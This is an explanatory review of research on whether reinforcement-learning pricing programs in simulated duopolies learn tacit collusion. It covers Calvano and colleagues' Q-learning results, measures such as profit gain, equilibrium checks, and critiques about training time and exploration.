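# How Robust Is the Finding That Reinforcement Learners Spontaneously Learn to Collude?

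## What collusion means and how the simulations work

Algorithmic collusion is the possibility that pricing programs run separately by competing firms keep prices above the level that competition would produce. Economists and competition authorities are interested in it because software now sets many prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, cite a sample of more than 1,600 best-selling Amazon items in which over a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015. Older pricing software follows rules that a person wrote. The newer programs discussed here use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, records what each earned and shifts towards those that earned more. Since 2020 researchers have put such programs into simulated markets and reported that prices settle well above the competitive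 level.

The finding that reinforcement learners spontaneously learn to collude combines two claims. The first is that prices end up high, and the second is that the programs have learned to keep them high by making price cuts unprofitable for each other. Prices can be high without any such strategy, and the evidence for the two claims differs considerably.

### The pricing game

The standard simulated market has two firms selling similar but not identical products. In each period, both firms set their prices at the same time, customers buy, and each firm collects its profit and sees what the other charged. This repeats without end, so economists call it a repeated game. A single period played on its own is the one-time game. Firms count later profit for less, and the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight they give to profit one period ahead. It is usually set to 0.95.

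Customers choose between the two products and a third option, buying neither. The share who buy from firm 1 follows the logit formula, a common description of how customers divide among similar goods:

q₁ = exp((a − p₁)/μ) / [exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, a is the quality of the products, a₀ is the appeal of buying neither, and μ is how different customers find the products. As μ approaches zero, the products become perfect substitutes and the cheaper firm takes all the sales. Each unit costs c to supply, so firm 1 earns (p₁ − c) · q₁ per period. The baseline of Calvano and colleagues, which later papers often reuse, sets a = 2, c = 1, a₀ = 0 and μ = 0.25.

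Two benchmark prices follow from these numbers. The Nash price is the price at which no firm gains by changing its own price in a one-time game. Here it is 1.473, and each firm earns 0.2229 per period. The Nash price is well above the unit cost of 1 because the products differ and some customers prefer each firm's version. In this literature, "competitive" means at the Nash price, and any higher price is supracompetitive. The monopoly price, which maximises the two firms' joint profit, is 1.925. At that price each firm earns 0.3375, or 51 percent more than at the Nash price, and the share of customers who buy from neither firm rises from about 6 percent to 27 percent.

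The game becomes small enough to work by hand if each firm may charge only these two prices, a reduction that den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, use to examine the learning process. One firm's profit per period is then:

| | Rival charges 1.925 | Rival charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 1.925 | 0.3375 | 0.1180 |
| Firm charges 1.473 | 0.3679 | 0.2229 |

A firm earns more by setting the low price, whether its rival sets the high price (0.3679 versus 0.3375) or the low price (0.2229 versus 0.1180). The one-time game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms set the low price although both would earn more if both set the high price.

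Repetition opens another possibility, because a firm can now react to what its rival did before. Suppose each firm charges the high price as long as both have always done so, and after any price cut charges the low price forever. Economists call this rule grim trigger. A firm that stays high earns 0.3375 in every period, a stream worth 0.3375/(1 − δ). A firm that undercuts earns 0.3679 once and 0.2229 ever after, worth 0.3679 + δ · 0.2229/(1 − δ). Staying high is the better course when

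δ > (0.3679 − 0.3375) / (0.3679 − 0.2229) = 0.0304 / 0.1450 ≈ 0.21

At δ = 0.95 the comparison is lopsided, 6.75 for staying high against about 4.60 for undercutting.

The punishment need not be permanent. Under a rule called win-stay-lose-shift, a firm charges the high price if the two prices matched in the previous period and the low price if they differed. After a price cut, both firms charge the low price for one period and then return to the high price. The firm that cut gains 0.0304 at once and loses 0.1146 one period later, so the cut is unprofitable once δ exceeds about 0.27. When a firm has more than two prices to choose from, it can gain more by undercutting less. Against a rival at 1.925, a price of about 1.66 earns roughly 0.41, which is more than the Nash price would earn. That is why Calvano and colleagues put the grim-trigger threshold for their full model at about 0.4 and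 not at 0.21.

Patient firms need not collude, however. Two firms that always charge the low price, whatever has happened before, are also each doing the best they can against the other, for any δ. Theory allows both outcomes but does not determine which one a pair of learning programs will reach, so researchers run simulations to find out.

### Why high prices are not enough

This literature takes its definition of collusion from Harrington (2019), *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*. Firms collude when they use strategies that reward a firm for keeping to a supracompetitive price and punish it for leaving that price. The high price is a result of collusion, and it can also arise without collusion. Harrington's example is a government price floor. If firms successfully lobby for a legal minimum above the competitive level, customers pay more, but the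 firms aren't colluding, because none of them keeps its price up for fear of how a rival would respond. Collusion requires rivals' future prices to depend on a firm's current price. When firms sustain high prices this way without agreement or communication, economists call it tacit collusion.

Calvano and colleagues give a practical reason to distinguish the two cases, even though a customer pays the same 1.80 in both. If prices are high only because the programs have overlooked an easy gain from cutting them, firms would probably discard the programs, and the high prices would end. If a reward-punishment scheme holds the price up, even a better program has no reason to cut it, so the high price can last. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) later called the second case genuine collusion and the first spurious. Collusion is most clearly spurious when punishment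 could not matter, either because the programs have no memory of past prices and so cannot retaliate, or because δ is near zero and no future loss outweighs a gain today.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, take two requirements for collusion from the older theory of repeated games. A pricing rule must prescribe a path of prices and respond to departures from it, and the response must make departing unprofitable. They add that a rule can still qualify if it also reacts to price increases. Usage is looser elsewhere. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) counts at least three different phenomena under the label "algorithmic collusion", including high prices set by programs with no memory.

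Harrington explains that in the United States, neither supracompetitive prices nor collusion as economists define it is illegal in itself. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements to limit competition, and courts look for some overt act of communication before finding that an agreement exists. Suppose two managers each buy a learning program without knowing about the other's purchase or foreseeing what the programs will do, and prices rise. Harrington argues that nobody has broken the law, because nobody agreed to anything.

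In the simulations, "spontaneous" means that nobody instructs the programs to collude and that they have no way to communicate. Each program's only objective is its own firm's discounted profit. Calvano and colleagues also give their programs no prior knowledge of demand or of the rival. Each of these programs receives only its own profit and the prices from the previous period.

Whether that counts as spontaneous in a business sense is debatable. Den Boer and colleagues point out that both simulated firms run the same algorithm, start it at the same moment and use the same settings and list of prices (abstract of the journal version of their paper, reproduced in Tinbergen Institute's *Study on autonomous algorithmic collusion as a threat to competition*, 2026). They argue that this much synchronisation suggests real firms would need an explicit cartel agreement to arrange it. Their objection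 is to how the firms came to have matching setups and doesn't dispute what the programs do from there.

### How the programs learn

Most of the simulations use Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989 for problems with a single decision-maker. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each state, or situation it could be in, and a column for each action it could take. In the pricing game, the state is usually the pair of prices from the previous period, and the action is the price to charge now. The two-price game has four states and two actions, so each firm's table has eight entries. The baseline of Calvano and colleagues has 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97, which makes 225 states and 3,375 entries for each firm.

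Every entry Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total discounted profit that follows from charging price a in state s and choosing well from then on. After each period the program revises one entry, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

The profit just earned is π. The new state is s′, and max Q(s′, a′) is the largest entry in that state's row, the program's current estimate of what future profits are worth from there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. With α = 0.15, the old estimate keeps 85 percent of the weight.

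Here is one update in the two-price game, with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. Each entry starts at what its price would earn if the rival chose at random forever, which is 4.555 for the high price and 5.908 for the low one. Suppose both firms charged the high price last period and happen to charge it again. The profit is 0.3375 and the best entry in the next state is 5.908, so the entry for the high price moves from 4.555 to 0.85 · 4.555 + 0.15 · (0.3375 + 0.95 · 5.908), or about 4.764. The other seven entries stay the same. It would take many more such coincidences to change what the program will charge, because the low price still has the larger entry.

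The term δ · max Q(s′, a′) could allow the threat of punishment to affect the values in the table. If the rival has learned to answer price cuts with price cuts, undercutting leads to states with low entries, and over many updates those low values reduce the entry for undercutting. This can happen without anyone programming the idea of punishment, but not if δ is zero or if the algorithm has no memory and so has no states to tell apart.

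A program that always charged the price with the largest entry would never find out about the others. The usual remedy is ε-greedy exploration. With probability ε, the exploration rate, the program draws a price at random from the whole list; otherwise it charges the price that it currently rates best. The exploration rate falls over time according to

ε = exp(−βt)

where t is the number of periods so far and β sets the speed of the decline. At the start ε is 1 and every price is random. With β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, the value in the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, about 67 percent of choices are still random draws after 100,000 periods, and about 2 percent after a million.

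Q-learning has been proven to find the best policy, under certain conditions, when a program learns alone in a stable environment. The proof does not cover two programs learning against each other, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing as it explores and revises its own table. The pair may never settle down, and if they do, neither program is guaranteed to have learned a best response to the other. Researchers therefore have to run simulations to find out what happens.

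### Two scales for measuring the outcome

Papers report where prices ended up on one of two scales. The profit gain, Δ, uses profits:

Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

The collusion index, CI, does the same with prices:

CI = (average price − Nash price) / (monopoly price − Nash price)

CI and Δ are both 0 when the two firms charge the Nash price and 1 when they charge the monopoly price. Between those prices, Δ is higher than CI, because profit climbs steeply as the firms first move up from the Nash price and flattens out near the monopoly price, where it reaches its maximum. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) reports that two firms that both charge the price midway between Nash and monopoly have a CI of 0.5 and a Δ of 0.70. Two-thirds of the way up, CI is 0.67 and Δ is about 0.86, so a paper that reports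 a CI of 0.67 and a paper that reports a Δ of 0.86 may have found the same prices.

No fixed conversion exists between CI and Δ either, because Δ also depends on how prices are spread between the firms. If one firm charges 1.925 and the other charges 1.473, the average price is again halfway and CI is again 0.5, but their average profit is only 0.243, which gives a Δ of about 0.17. Confusingly, Eschenbaum and Meylahn call the profit-based measure the "Collusion Index".

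Small values of Δ also need careful interpretation because the exact Nash price is not among the 15 prices in the baseline. Two firms that settle on the nearest available price above it already show a Δ of about 0.12. Den Boer and colleagues object to interpreting a high Δ as a degree of collusion. Two programs that always charge the monopoly price, whatever the rival does, would score 1, even though either firm could undercut the other forever without provoking a response.

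## The simulations that reported collusion

Simulated Q-learning firms earned more than the Nash profit long before 2020. In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) simulated Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce instead of what price to charge. The market price falls as total output rises, so firms that want a higher price have to hold output back. Most of the firms had no memory of earlier periods, so they could not have punished a rival, but they still held output back.

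Waltman, in *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality*, a 2011 thesis that reprints the study, gives the full figures. The market price is 40 minus total output, and each unit costs 4 to make. At the Nash equilibrium two firms produce 24 units between them and earn 288, while a monopolist would produce 18 and earn 324. The simulations covered firms with no memory, firms that remembered the previous period but ignored future profit (δ = 0), and firms that remembered it and looked ahead (δ = 0.9). Each run lasted a million periods. With a learning rate of 0.5, total output at the end, averaged over 100 runs, was:

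| Number of firms | Nash output | No memory | Memory, δ = 0 | Memory, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.0 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 27.0 | 21.5 | 22.9 | 21.5 |
| 4 | 28.8 | 22.1 | 24.1 | 23.8 |
| 5 | 30.0 | 22.2 | 24.4 | 23.6 |
| 6 | 30.9 | 22.6 | 24.7 | 21.9 |

The two-firm results, converted to the profit gain Δ, are about 0.74 for firms without memory, 0.73 for short-sighted firms with memory and 0.83 for far-sighted ones. Fear of retaliation could have restrained only the far-sighted firms, but the others achieved most of the same gain. Waltman and Kaymak called all three results collusive because they applied the word to any joint profit above the Nash level.

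Calvano and colleagues suspected that the firms had failed to learn. They wrote that the short-sighted and memoryless firms had cut output even more than the firms capable of collusion. The table supports this only for memoryless firms in markets of four or five. With two firms, the far-sighted pair cut output most. Their suspicion is still reasonable, because firms that cannot retaliate should not have a Δ anywhere near 0.74.

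Waltman and Kaymak offered their own explanation and proved it for two memoryless firms with two output levels each. Suppose each firm can produce 12 units, its Nash output, or 10. If both produce 12, each earns 144, and if both produce 10, each earns 160. If one produces 10 and the other 12, the first earns 140 and the second 168. The firms explore by a logit rule, also called Boltzmann exploration, so a firm experiments less often when its estimates for the two outputs are further apart. When both firms have settled on 12, their estimates differ by at most about 4, so experiments are fairly common. Eventually both firms try 10 in the same period and find that they earn more. Once they have settled on 10, the estimates differ by about 16 and experiments become rare. If the parameter that governs randomness is 2, firms settled on 12 try 10 together about once in 70 periods, while firms settled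 on 10 go about 1,500 periods before either tries 12. As the randomness fades, they produce 10 nearly all the time.

In this account, output stays low because the firms seldom test the alternative, not because they deter one another. The proof requires a learning rate above a threshold (0.2 in this example) and depends on the exploration rule. Waltman and Kaymak report that firms with a fixed chance of experimenting typically spend most of their time at the Nash output.

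### High profits across 10,000 learning settings

Calvano and colleagues therefore had to show that their programs earned high profits and that these profits did not come from poor learning. They ran 1,000 sessions of the 15-price baseline game for each combination of learning settings. Each program remembers both prices from the previous period, so there are 225 possible states. In a session, the same two programs play each other until neither has changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 consecutive periods. Nearly all sessions ended this way, usually after several hundred thousand periods or more, and the researchers stopped any that reached a billion.

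They tested 100 values each of the learning rate α, from 0.025 to 0.25, and the speed β at which exploration declines. At the fastest decline, random choices alone would visit each entry of the table four times on average, which the researchers considered barely enough for decent learning. At the slowest, random choices would visit each entry about 450 times. Across all combinations of the two settings, the average Δ stayed between 70 and 90 percent. Prices were almost always above the Nash price and rarely as high as the monopoly price.

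They studied one point on the grid more closely, with α = 0.15 and β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, where random exploration visits each entry about 20 times. Δ averaged 85 percent there, with a standard deviation of 11 points between sessions. The pairs reached this profit with different pricing patterns. In 28 percent of sessions the two programs charged the same constant price, and in 37 percent they charged constant but different prices. Another 24 percent of pairs alternated between two sets of prices, and the remaining 12 percent went through longer cycles. The programs were identical at the start, so these differences come from the random history of each session.

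### Were the programs playing best responses?

A pair of pricing rules is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if neither firm could raise its total discounted profit by changing only its own rule. Calvano and colleagues could check this exactly. They froze one program's final rule, which left the second program with a single decision-maker's problem in a stable environment, and solved for the true value of every price in every state. They then compared the best possible rule with the one the second program had learned, and repeated the check with the roles reversed.

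In 50.5 percent of sessions, both programs were playing a best response in every state they visited, which is called being in equilibrium "on path". The share was 67 percent among pairs with constant prices, 29 percent among pairs that alternated between two sets of prices, and 2.5 percent among pairs with longer cycles. Programs that were not playing a best response usually lost little by it. The loss averaged 0.2 percent of discounted profit over all sessions and was not above 1.2 percent at any point on the grid. Often a program had chosen the listed price just above or below the ideal one.

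The sessions that ended in equilibrium are the strongest evidence in the paper that the programs had learned more than to charge high prices. If keeping a price above the competitive level is a best response, undercutting must be unprofitable because of how the rival prices afterward. These sessions had an average Δ of 85 percent, the same as the full set, so they were not just the ones that had settled near the Nash price. Calvano and colleagues also forced programs to cut their prices, and rivals usually responded with cuts of their own, which is consistent with this interpretation.

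The evidence for equilibrium play is less complete than the profit figures, though. When exploration declined quickly, many pairs were out of equilibrium, yet the profit gain Δ was still 70 percent or more. Calvano and colleagues report a correlation of 0.12 between profit gain and equilibrium play across the grid, and they take the positive sign to mean that high prices do not depend on mistakes. But with a correlation that weak, equilibrium play accounts for very little of the variation in profit gain.

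The programs almost never met a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which requires a best response in every state, including states that the pair never reaches. Theorists use it to rule out threats that a firm would not want to carry out. Calvano and colleagues did not expect trial-and-error learners to meet it across 225 states, and they reported that falling short of a best response led to an average loss of 1.8 percent over all states.

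### Markets where collusion should be impossible

If the learning process itself pushed prices up, it should do so even where collusion makes no sense. Calvano and colleagues tested two such cases.

In the first test, Calvano and colleagues reduced the discount factor δ. The profit gain fell smoothly from over 80 percent to 16 percent at δ = 0.35, and the spacing of the listed prices alone can account for 12 of those 16 points. The fall began well before δ reached the grim-trigger threshold of about 0.4, so these learners need a higher δ than the theory requires. Below 0.35 the profit gain rose again slightly, which theory does not predict. The researchers think that a lower δ gives new information more weight in each update, which disrupts learning while the rival is still exploring. By that explanation, some of the small gain remaining at low δ comes from imperfect learning.

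In the second case, Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory. The profit gain was again modest, only slightly above what the list of prices would produce by itself and far below the 0.74 of Waltman and Kaymak's memoryless firms. The exploration rules may explain much of the gap. Calvano and colleagues' programs explore at a rate that depends only on time, and Waltman and Kaymak had found that their effect depended on using a rate based on the firm's estimates. The two markets also differ in other ways, including whether firms choose prices or quantities.

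Calvano and colleagues conclude that programs which price high except when they must price competitively have learned "more sophisticated strategies". The comparison supports this conclusion, but removing memory changes two things. It makes punishment impossible, and it also makes learning much easier, because a program without memory has 15 entries to learn instead of 3,375 and visits each one far more often at the same exploration settings.

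### Harder markets

Calvano and colleagues then changed the market in ways that economists expect to hinder collusion, keeping α and β at the values above.

| Change to the baseline | Profit gain Δ |
|---|---|
| None (two identical firms) | 85 percent |
| Three firms | 64 percent |
| Four firms | 56 percent |
| One firm's unit cost is 0.5 instead of 1 | 76 percent |
| One firm's unit cost is 0.25 instead of 1 | 71 percent |
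| Demand varies at random, smaller shocks | 80 percent |
| Demand varies at random, larger shocks | 70 percent |
| Products are perfect substitutes | over 77 percent |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | under 60 percent |

The profit gain also stayed above 60 percent under the other starting values and price lists that they tried.

Part of the fall with more firms occurs because the algorithms have more to learn. Each additional firm multiplies the number of states by 15, so the table grows from 3,375 entries with two firms to about 50,000 with three and over 750,000 with four. When Calvano and colleagues compensated by slowing the decline in exploration and lowering the learning rate, the three-firm figure rose to about 75 percent.

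Unequal costs reduce Δ for a different reason. Maximising joint profit would require the lower-cost firm to expand and the higher-cost firm to contract, which the higher-cost firm has little reason to accept without side payments. The programs instead settled on prices that favoured the higher-cost firm. At the widest cost gap, the ratio of its profit to its Nash profit was 44 percent higher than the same ratio for the lower-cost firm. Calvano and colleagues infer that unequal costs did not make coordination harder and only led the programs to an outcome with a lower total profit.

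Random entry had the largest effect, removing most of the evidence for a collusive strategy. An outside firm joined the market, stayed for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average, and then left for about as long. Fewer than 10 percent of sessions were in equilibrium on path. Punishments were mild, and in a sizable fraction of cases a price cut was profitable. Yet prices remained high, and profits were still well above the Nash level.

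### Firms that take turns

Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, studied a duopoly in which the firms take turns setting prices, because real competitors are unlikely to change their prices at exactly the same moment. Each price lasts two periods, and the rival responds halfway through. The model comes from Maskin and Tirole. The products are identical, production is free, and the cheaper firm serves the whole market, with demand equal to 1 minus its price. The monopoly price is 0.5, which gives each firm a profit of 0.125 per period if both charge it. Each firm's pricing program takes only its rival's current price as input, so it needs no memory of older prices.

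The competitive benchmark also differs here. Theory predicts that when patient firms take turns, even strong competition can produce an Edgeworth cycle, in which firms undercut each other step by step until the price is very low, then one raises its price sharply and the undercutting starts again. Klein used the most competitive of these cycles as the benchmark, with a profit of about 0.061 per period, a more demanding standard than a price equal to cost.

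Klein ran 1,000 simulations with seven possible prices, δ = 0.95 and 500,000 periods of learning. Of these, 667 ended in what the paper calls a collusive equilibrium, meaning that profit was above the benchmark and neither program could do better against the other's rule. Joint profit was at its maximum in 241 of the 667. Patience mattered, as it did with simultaneous pricing, and at a low δ the programs consistently settled on the static Nash outcome.

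When the list of prices was lengthened to 25, almost no run ended in a Nash equilibrium, although average profit was still above the benchmark. Most pairs instead fell into cycles in which the same program always made the costly jump back to a high price, while its rival earned about as much as it would have under full collusion, or even more. In Maskin and Tirole's theory, the firms randomise over who makes the jump, but Q-learning cannot learn to randomise. Always raising the price first, at a loss that benefits the rival, is hard to describe as a successful collusive strategy, even though customers pay more than they would under the competitive benchmark.

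Averages hide differences of this kind. Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, points out that in simulations of the same alternating type, a single average price can represent several distinct fixed prices and cycles. Klein's average profit looks similar with seven prices and with 25, but only the seven-price simulations produce more than a few equilibria.

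Calvano and colleagues dispute that taking turns is the more realistic assumption. They argue that software can change a price very quickly, so a firm has no reason to keep the same price for two periods. They add that holding prices fixed may itself make coordination easier, as earlier theory and laboratory experiments had suggested. The first claim does not depend on which assumption is more realistic, because both timings produce high prices.

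Ballestero's thesis, *Collusion and artificial intelligence*, adds random production costs to alternating Q-learning. When uncertainty is moderate, the programs can still settle on a fixed price or an Edgeworth cycle. As uncertainty grows, only price wars remain. Profits in these simulations are above the competitive level, but uncertainty makes collusive outcomes harder to reach.

### Firms that cannot see what their rivals do

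In the studies by Klein and by Calvano and colleagues, each program sees its rival's price. This is realistic for a marketplace like Amazon, where sellers can look up each other's prices, but less so for electricity or financial markets. If a firm sees only that the market price has dropped, it can't be sure whether a rival cheated or demand was weak.

Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, tested this with a classic model by Green and Porter, in which two firms choose quantities and demand is randomly high or low. Each program sees only the previous period's market price, and for about a third of the possible prices, it cannot work out what its rival produced. With the same learning settings as the 2020 study, the profit gain was 76 percent.

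The researchers ran three more versions to find out how much of the shortfall was due to the hidden outputs:

| | Demand constant | Demand random |
|---|---|---|
| Programs see each other's output | 84 percent | 80 percent |
| Programs see only the market price | 90 percent | 76 percent |

In the bottom-left case, demand is constant, so the programs can infer the rival's output from the market price. They do better there than in the case above it, perhaps because they have fewer states to learn. Random demand lowers Δ by 4 points when outputs are visible and by 13 when they are not. The researchers attribute the difference, about 9 points, to imperfect monitoring. With a wider range of demand shocks, Δ was 72 percent when outputs were hidden and 84 percent when they were visible. It was 73 percent with three firms and 67 percent with four.

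In Green and Porter's theory, a low market price sets off a price war of fixed length, whether or not anyone cheated. A program with only a one-period memory cannot track how long a war has lasted. Calzolari and colleagues found that, averaged over 1,000 sessions, the programs learned to produce more after a low price, but not enough more to keep the price down. The price recovers a little, the next response is weaker, and the war fades out. The researchers say that individual rules vary considerably, so a typical pair may not follow this pattern.

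### Limits that the researchers named

Calvano and colleagues presented their 2020 study as a proof of concept. They chose Q-learning partly because it is simple and has few parameters, each with a clear economic meaning, and they acknowledged that little is known about the software firms actually use. Their programs took hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, and the researchers left open whether collusion could arise on a commercially realistic time scale. They called for further work with algorithms that learn faster or start with some knowledge of how markets work.

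They also acknowledged that their market was simple. They had introduced each complication separately, and they had not tried lasting shocks to a single firm's costs or demand, which would be hard for its rival to interpret. If a firm cuts its price because its own costs have fallen, a rival that cannot see those costs may mistake the cut for a breach of the tacit understanding and start a price war.

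Calvano and colleagues were also concerned that the competing programs were all of the same type. Tacit collusion depends largely on coordination, which they thought might be easier between two copies of one algorithm than between different algorithms. Their own results gave some support to this concern, since profits dropped sharply when they paired programs from different sessions. They wanted to understand the learning process better too, in part because it could reveal what makes collusion break down.

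## How long the agents must train

Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs needed about 400,000 periods to settle when exploration ended early and several million when it lasted longest. They averaged 850,000 periods in the middle of the parameter grid, with α = 0.125 and β = 10⁻⁵. Critics have objected that no firm would wait that long. If they are right, neither the high prices nor the collusive strategies would appear outside a simulation.

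### Why learning takes so long

Filling in the table takes only a small part of the training time. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, calculates that programs pricing at random would visit each of the 3,375 entries 20 times, on average, in 67,500 periods. But a program cannot learn to collude with a rival that prices at random, because such a rival doesn't punish price cuts. Each program has to keep learning until its rival mostly follows its own table.

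At β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, 67 percent of choices are still random after 100,000 periods, so both programs follow their tables in the same period only 11 percent of the time. After a million periods, the figure is 96 percent. Exploration ends sooner at the middle of the grid, but even there the formula exp(−βt) gives 37 percent random choices at period 100,000. The published figure is 14 percent, which fits the fastest decline on the grid. Calvano and colleagues report that sessions settled only once exploration had nearly ended. Their stopping rule also requires 100,000 periods without change, which adds to the length of training.

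### When collusive strategies become possible

Making exploration decline faster helps less than one would expect, and Den Boer and colleagues used the two-price game to show why. They held ε fixed and asked which pairs of pricing rules are best responses to each other when the rival prices at random with probability ε. With only 16 possible rules per firm, they could check all 256 pairs. At δ = 0.95 and high ε, the only equilibrium is for both firms always to charge the low price. Grim trigger becomes an equilibrium when ε falls below 0.515, and win-stay-lose-shift when it falls below 0.292.

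The second threshold follows from the profits in the two-price game. Suppose the two prices matched last period, so under win-stay-lose-shift both firms now intend to charge the high price. The rival draws at random with probability ε, and half of its draws are the low price. A firm that undercuts gains, on average,

0.0304 + 0.037ε

in the current period. Undercutting also makes it likely that the prices will differ, in which case both firms intend to charge the low price next period. The expected cost of that is

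0.95 · (1 − ε) · (0.1146 − 0.182ε)

The factor 1 − ε appears because the rival sometimes picks its price at random, which can make the prices match or differ whatever the firm does. The last bracket shrinks as ε rises because the rival's next price is also partly random.

| Exploration rate ε | Gain from undercutting now | Expected cost next period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.109 |
| 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.082 |
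| 0.292 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.011 |

At ε = 0.5 the threat of punishment is far too weak to prevent undercutting, even if both firms follow the rule whenever they aren't exploring.

Den Boer and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations in which the exploration rate ε declined over time. They set β = 10⁻⁴, which made ε decline faster than in the 15-price game, because a game with two prices needs less exploration. ε reached 0.515 at period 6,633 and 0.292 at period 12,308. Almost no pair used win-stay-lose-shift before period 12,308, but 41 percent adopted it between then and about period 40,000. Another 2.4 percent ended with grim trigger, and 3.6 percent ended with the low price in every state. The remaining 53 percent settled on pairs of rules that were not equilibria. By the end, both firms charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, so much of the high pricing did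 not come from a collusive equilibrium.

Pairs take time to switch to win-stay-lose-shift after it becomes possible, because they first have to discover that charging the high price together is profitable. Until then, most programs prefer the low price in every state, so two of them reach the state in which both charged the high price only if both draw it at random in the same period. The probability of this is ε²/4, or about once in 47 periods at period 12,308 and once in 12,000 by period 40,000. Once there, they have to charge the high price together again, at first also by chance, until the entry for the high price exceeds the one for the low price in both tables. If this happens in only one table, that firm charges the high price alone, earns 0.1180, and lowers its estimate again. A pair therefore needs several lucky draws close together, while random draws are becoming rarer.

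Den Boer and colleagues tried to shorten the process. Starting ε at 0.292 removed the initial wait, but learning was still slow, and the share of pairs reaching win-stay-lose-shift fell from 41 to 36 percent. A firm would also have trouble choosing that starting value, because it depends on profits the firm doesn't yet know. A constant ε of 0.1 produced much less collusion. Changing the speed of decline had these effects:

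| β | Period when win-stay-lose-shift becomes possible | Pairs ending in grim trigger or win-stay-lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,230,860 | 55 percent |
| 10⁻⁵ | 123,086 | 54 percent |
| 10⁻⁴ | 12,309 | 46 percent |
| 10⁻³ | 1,231 | 16 percent |
| 10⁻² | 123 | 1 percent |

Collusion is rarer when exploration declines faster, but it still occurs. At β = 10⁻³, the collusive rule becomes possible after about 1,200 periods, and roughly one pair of agents in six still ends in a collusive equilibrium.

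These periods apply only to the two-price game. For any number of prices, den Boer and colleagues prove that no collusive equilibrium exists while ε is close enough to 1. With the 15-price list, both firms would then charge about 1.58, the price that earns the most against a rival that picks prices at random. They could not calculate the ε at which collusion becomes possible with 15 prices, because the number of pairs of rules to check has 530 digits.

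Xu and Zhao (2024), in *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that even longer training would remove the high prices. For a class of symmetric games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and price competition, they prove that only strict Nash equilibria are stochastically stable. Roughly, this means that a learning process which never quite stops experimenting spends nearly all its time at those equilibria in the long run. They conclude that high prices come from too little learning rather than from learned strategies. The table above shows no such effect, since collusion was at least as common when exploration declined more slowly. But exploration declines toward zero in those simulations, so they don't test a claim about learners that keep experimenting. The low collusion under a constant ε fits their argument better.

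### How far ahead the firm looks

Suppose a firm did run the programs for long enough. Den Boer and colleagues asked what the eventual profits would be worth to it. At δ = 0.95 a profit t periods ahead has weight 0.95ᵗ. In the 15-price game, a firm's profit in a single period is never below 0.0911 or above 0.4270. Whatever prices the firms charge, profits after period T therefore make up at most 0.95ᵀ · 0.4270/0.0911 of the total. This share falls below 0.1 percent when

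T > ln(0.0911 / (1000 · 0.4270)) / ln(0.95) ≈ 164.8

Profits after period 165 hardly affect the objective, and by period 400,000 the weight on profit is a decimal with about 8,900 zeros after the point. In the first 165 periods, even when exploration declines at the fastest rate on the grid, a program follows its table less than once on average, so its profits depend on which prices are on the list and not on anything it has learned.

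The 2022 working paper concluded that the simulations did not show Q-learning systematically learning to collude. In the version published in *Management Science* in 2026, den Boer and colleagues base their objection more directly on time. They accept that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, but "only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective".

For a more patient firm with δ = 0.999975, the same formula gives a horizon of about 338,000 periods, although the working paper prints a figure just over 400,000. But in the two-price game, the share of pairs reaching a collusive equilibrium fell to zero as δ approached 1. Den Boer and colleagues suggest that exploration ends before the table entries can rise to the much larger values that patience implies. Earning 0.3375 forever is worth 6.75 at δ = 0.95 but 13,500 at δ = 0.999975. Slowing the decline in exploration to β = 10⁻⁵ did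 not solve this. In the 15-price game, the profit gain Δ also fell, but it stayed between 70 and 90 percent.

The 165-period limit follows from the model, but its practical meaning depends on the length of a period. No firm discounts profit by 5 percent an hour. Frick points out that even δ = 0.99 per half hour would make a profit one year away worth about 10⁻⁷⁷ of the same profit today. If 0.95 is a yearly discount factor and firms change prices hourly, δ is about 0.999994 per period and the limit is 165 years. A million hourly periods take 114 years, so the eventual profits would fall within it. With realistic discounting, the more serious obstacles are the calendar time that training takes and the difficulty of learning when δ is close to 1.

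### Early gains and short periods

Calvano and colleagues anticipated the objection about time and pointed out that profits rise long before the programs settle. Because even random pricing from their price list earns more than the Nash profit, they compared their programs with hypothetical ones that charge the Nash price whenever they aren't exploring. The real programs soon earned slightly more than these, and the gap then grew. This is evidence that prices rise early, but it doesn't show that the programs learn early to punish price cuts. Calvano and colleagues checked for best responses only after learning had ended, and den Boer and colleagues' argument implies that collusive rules cannot be equilibria while exploration is still high.

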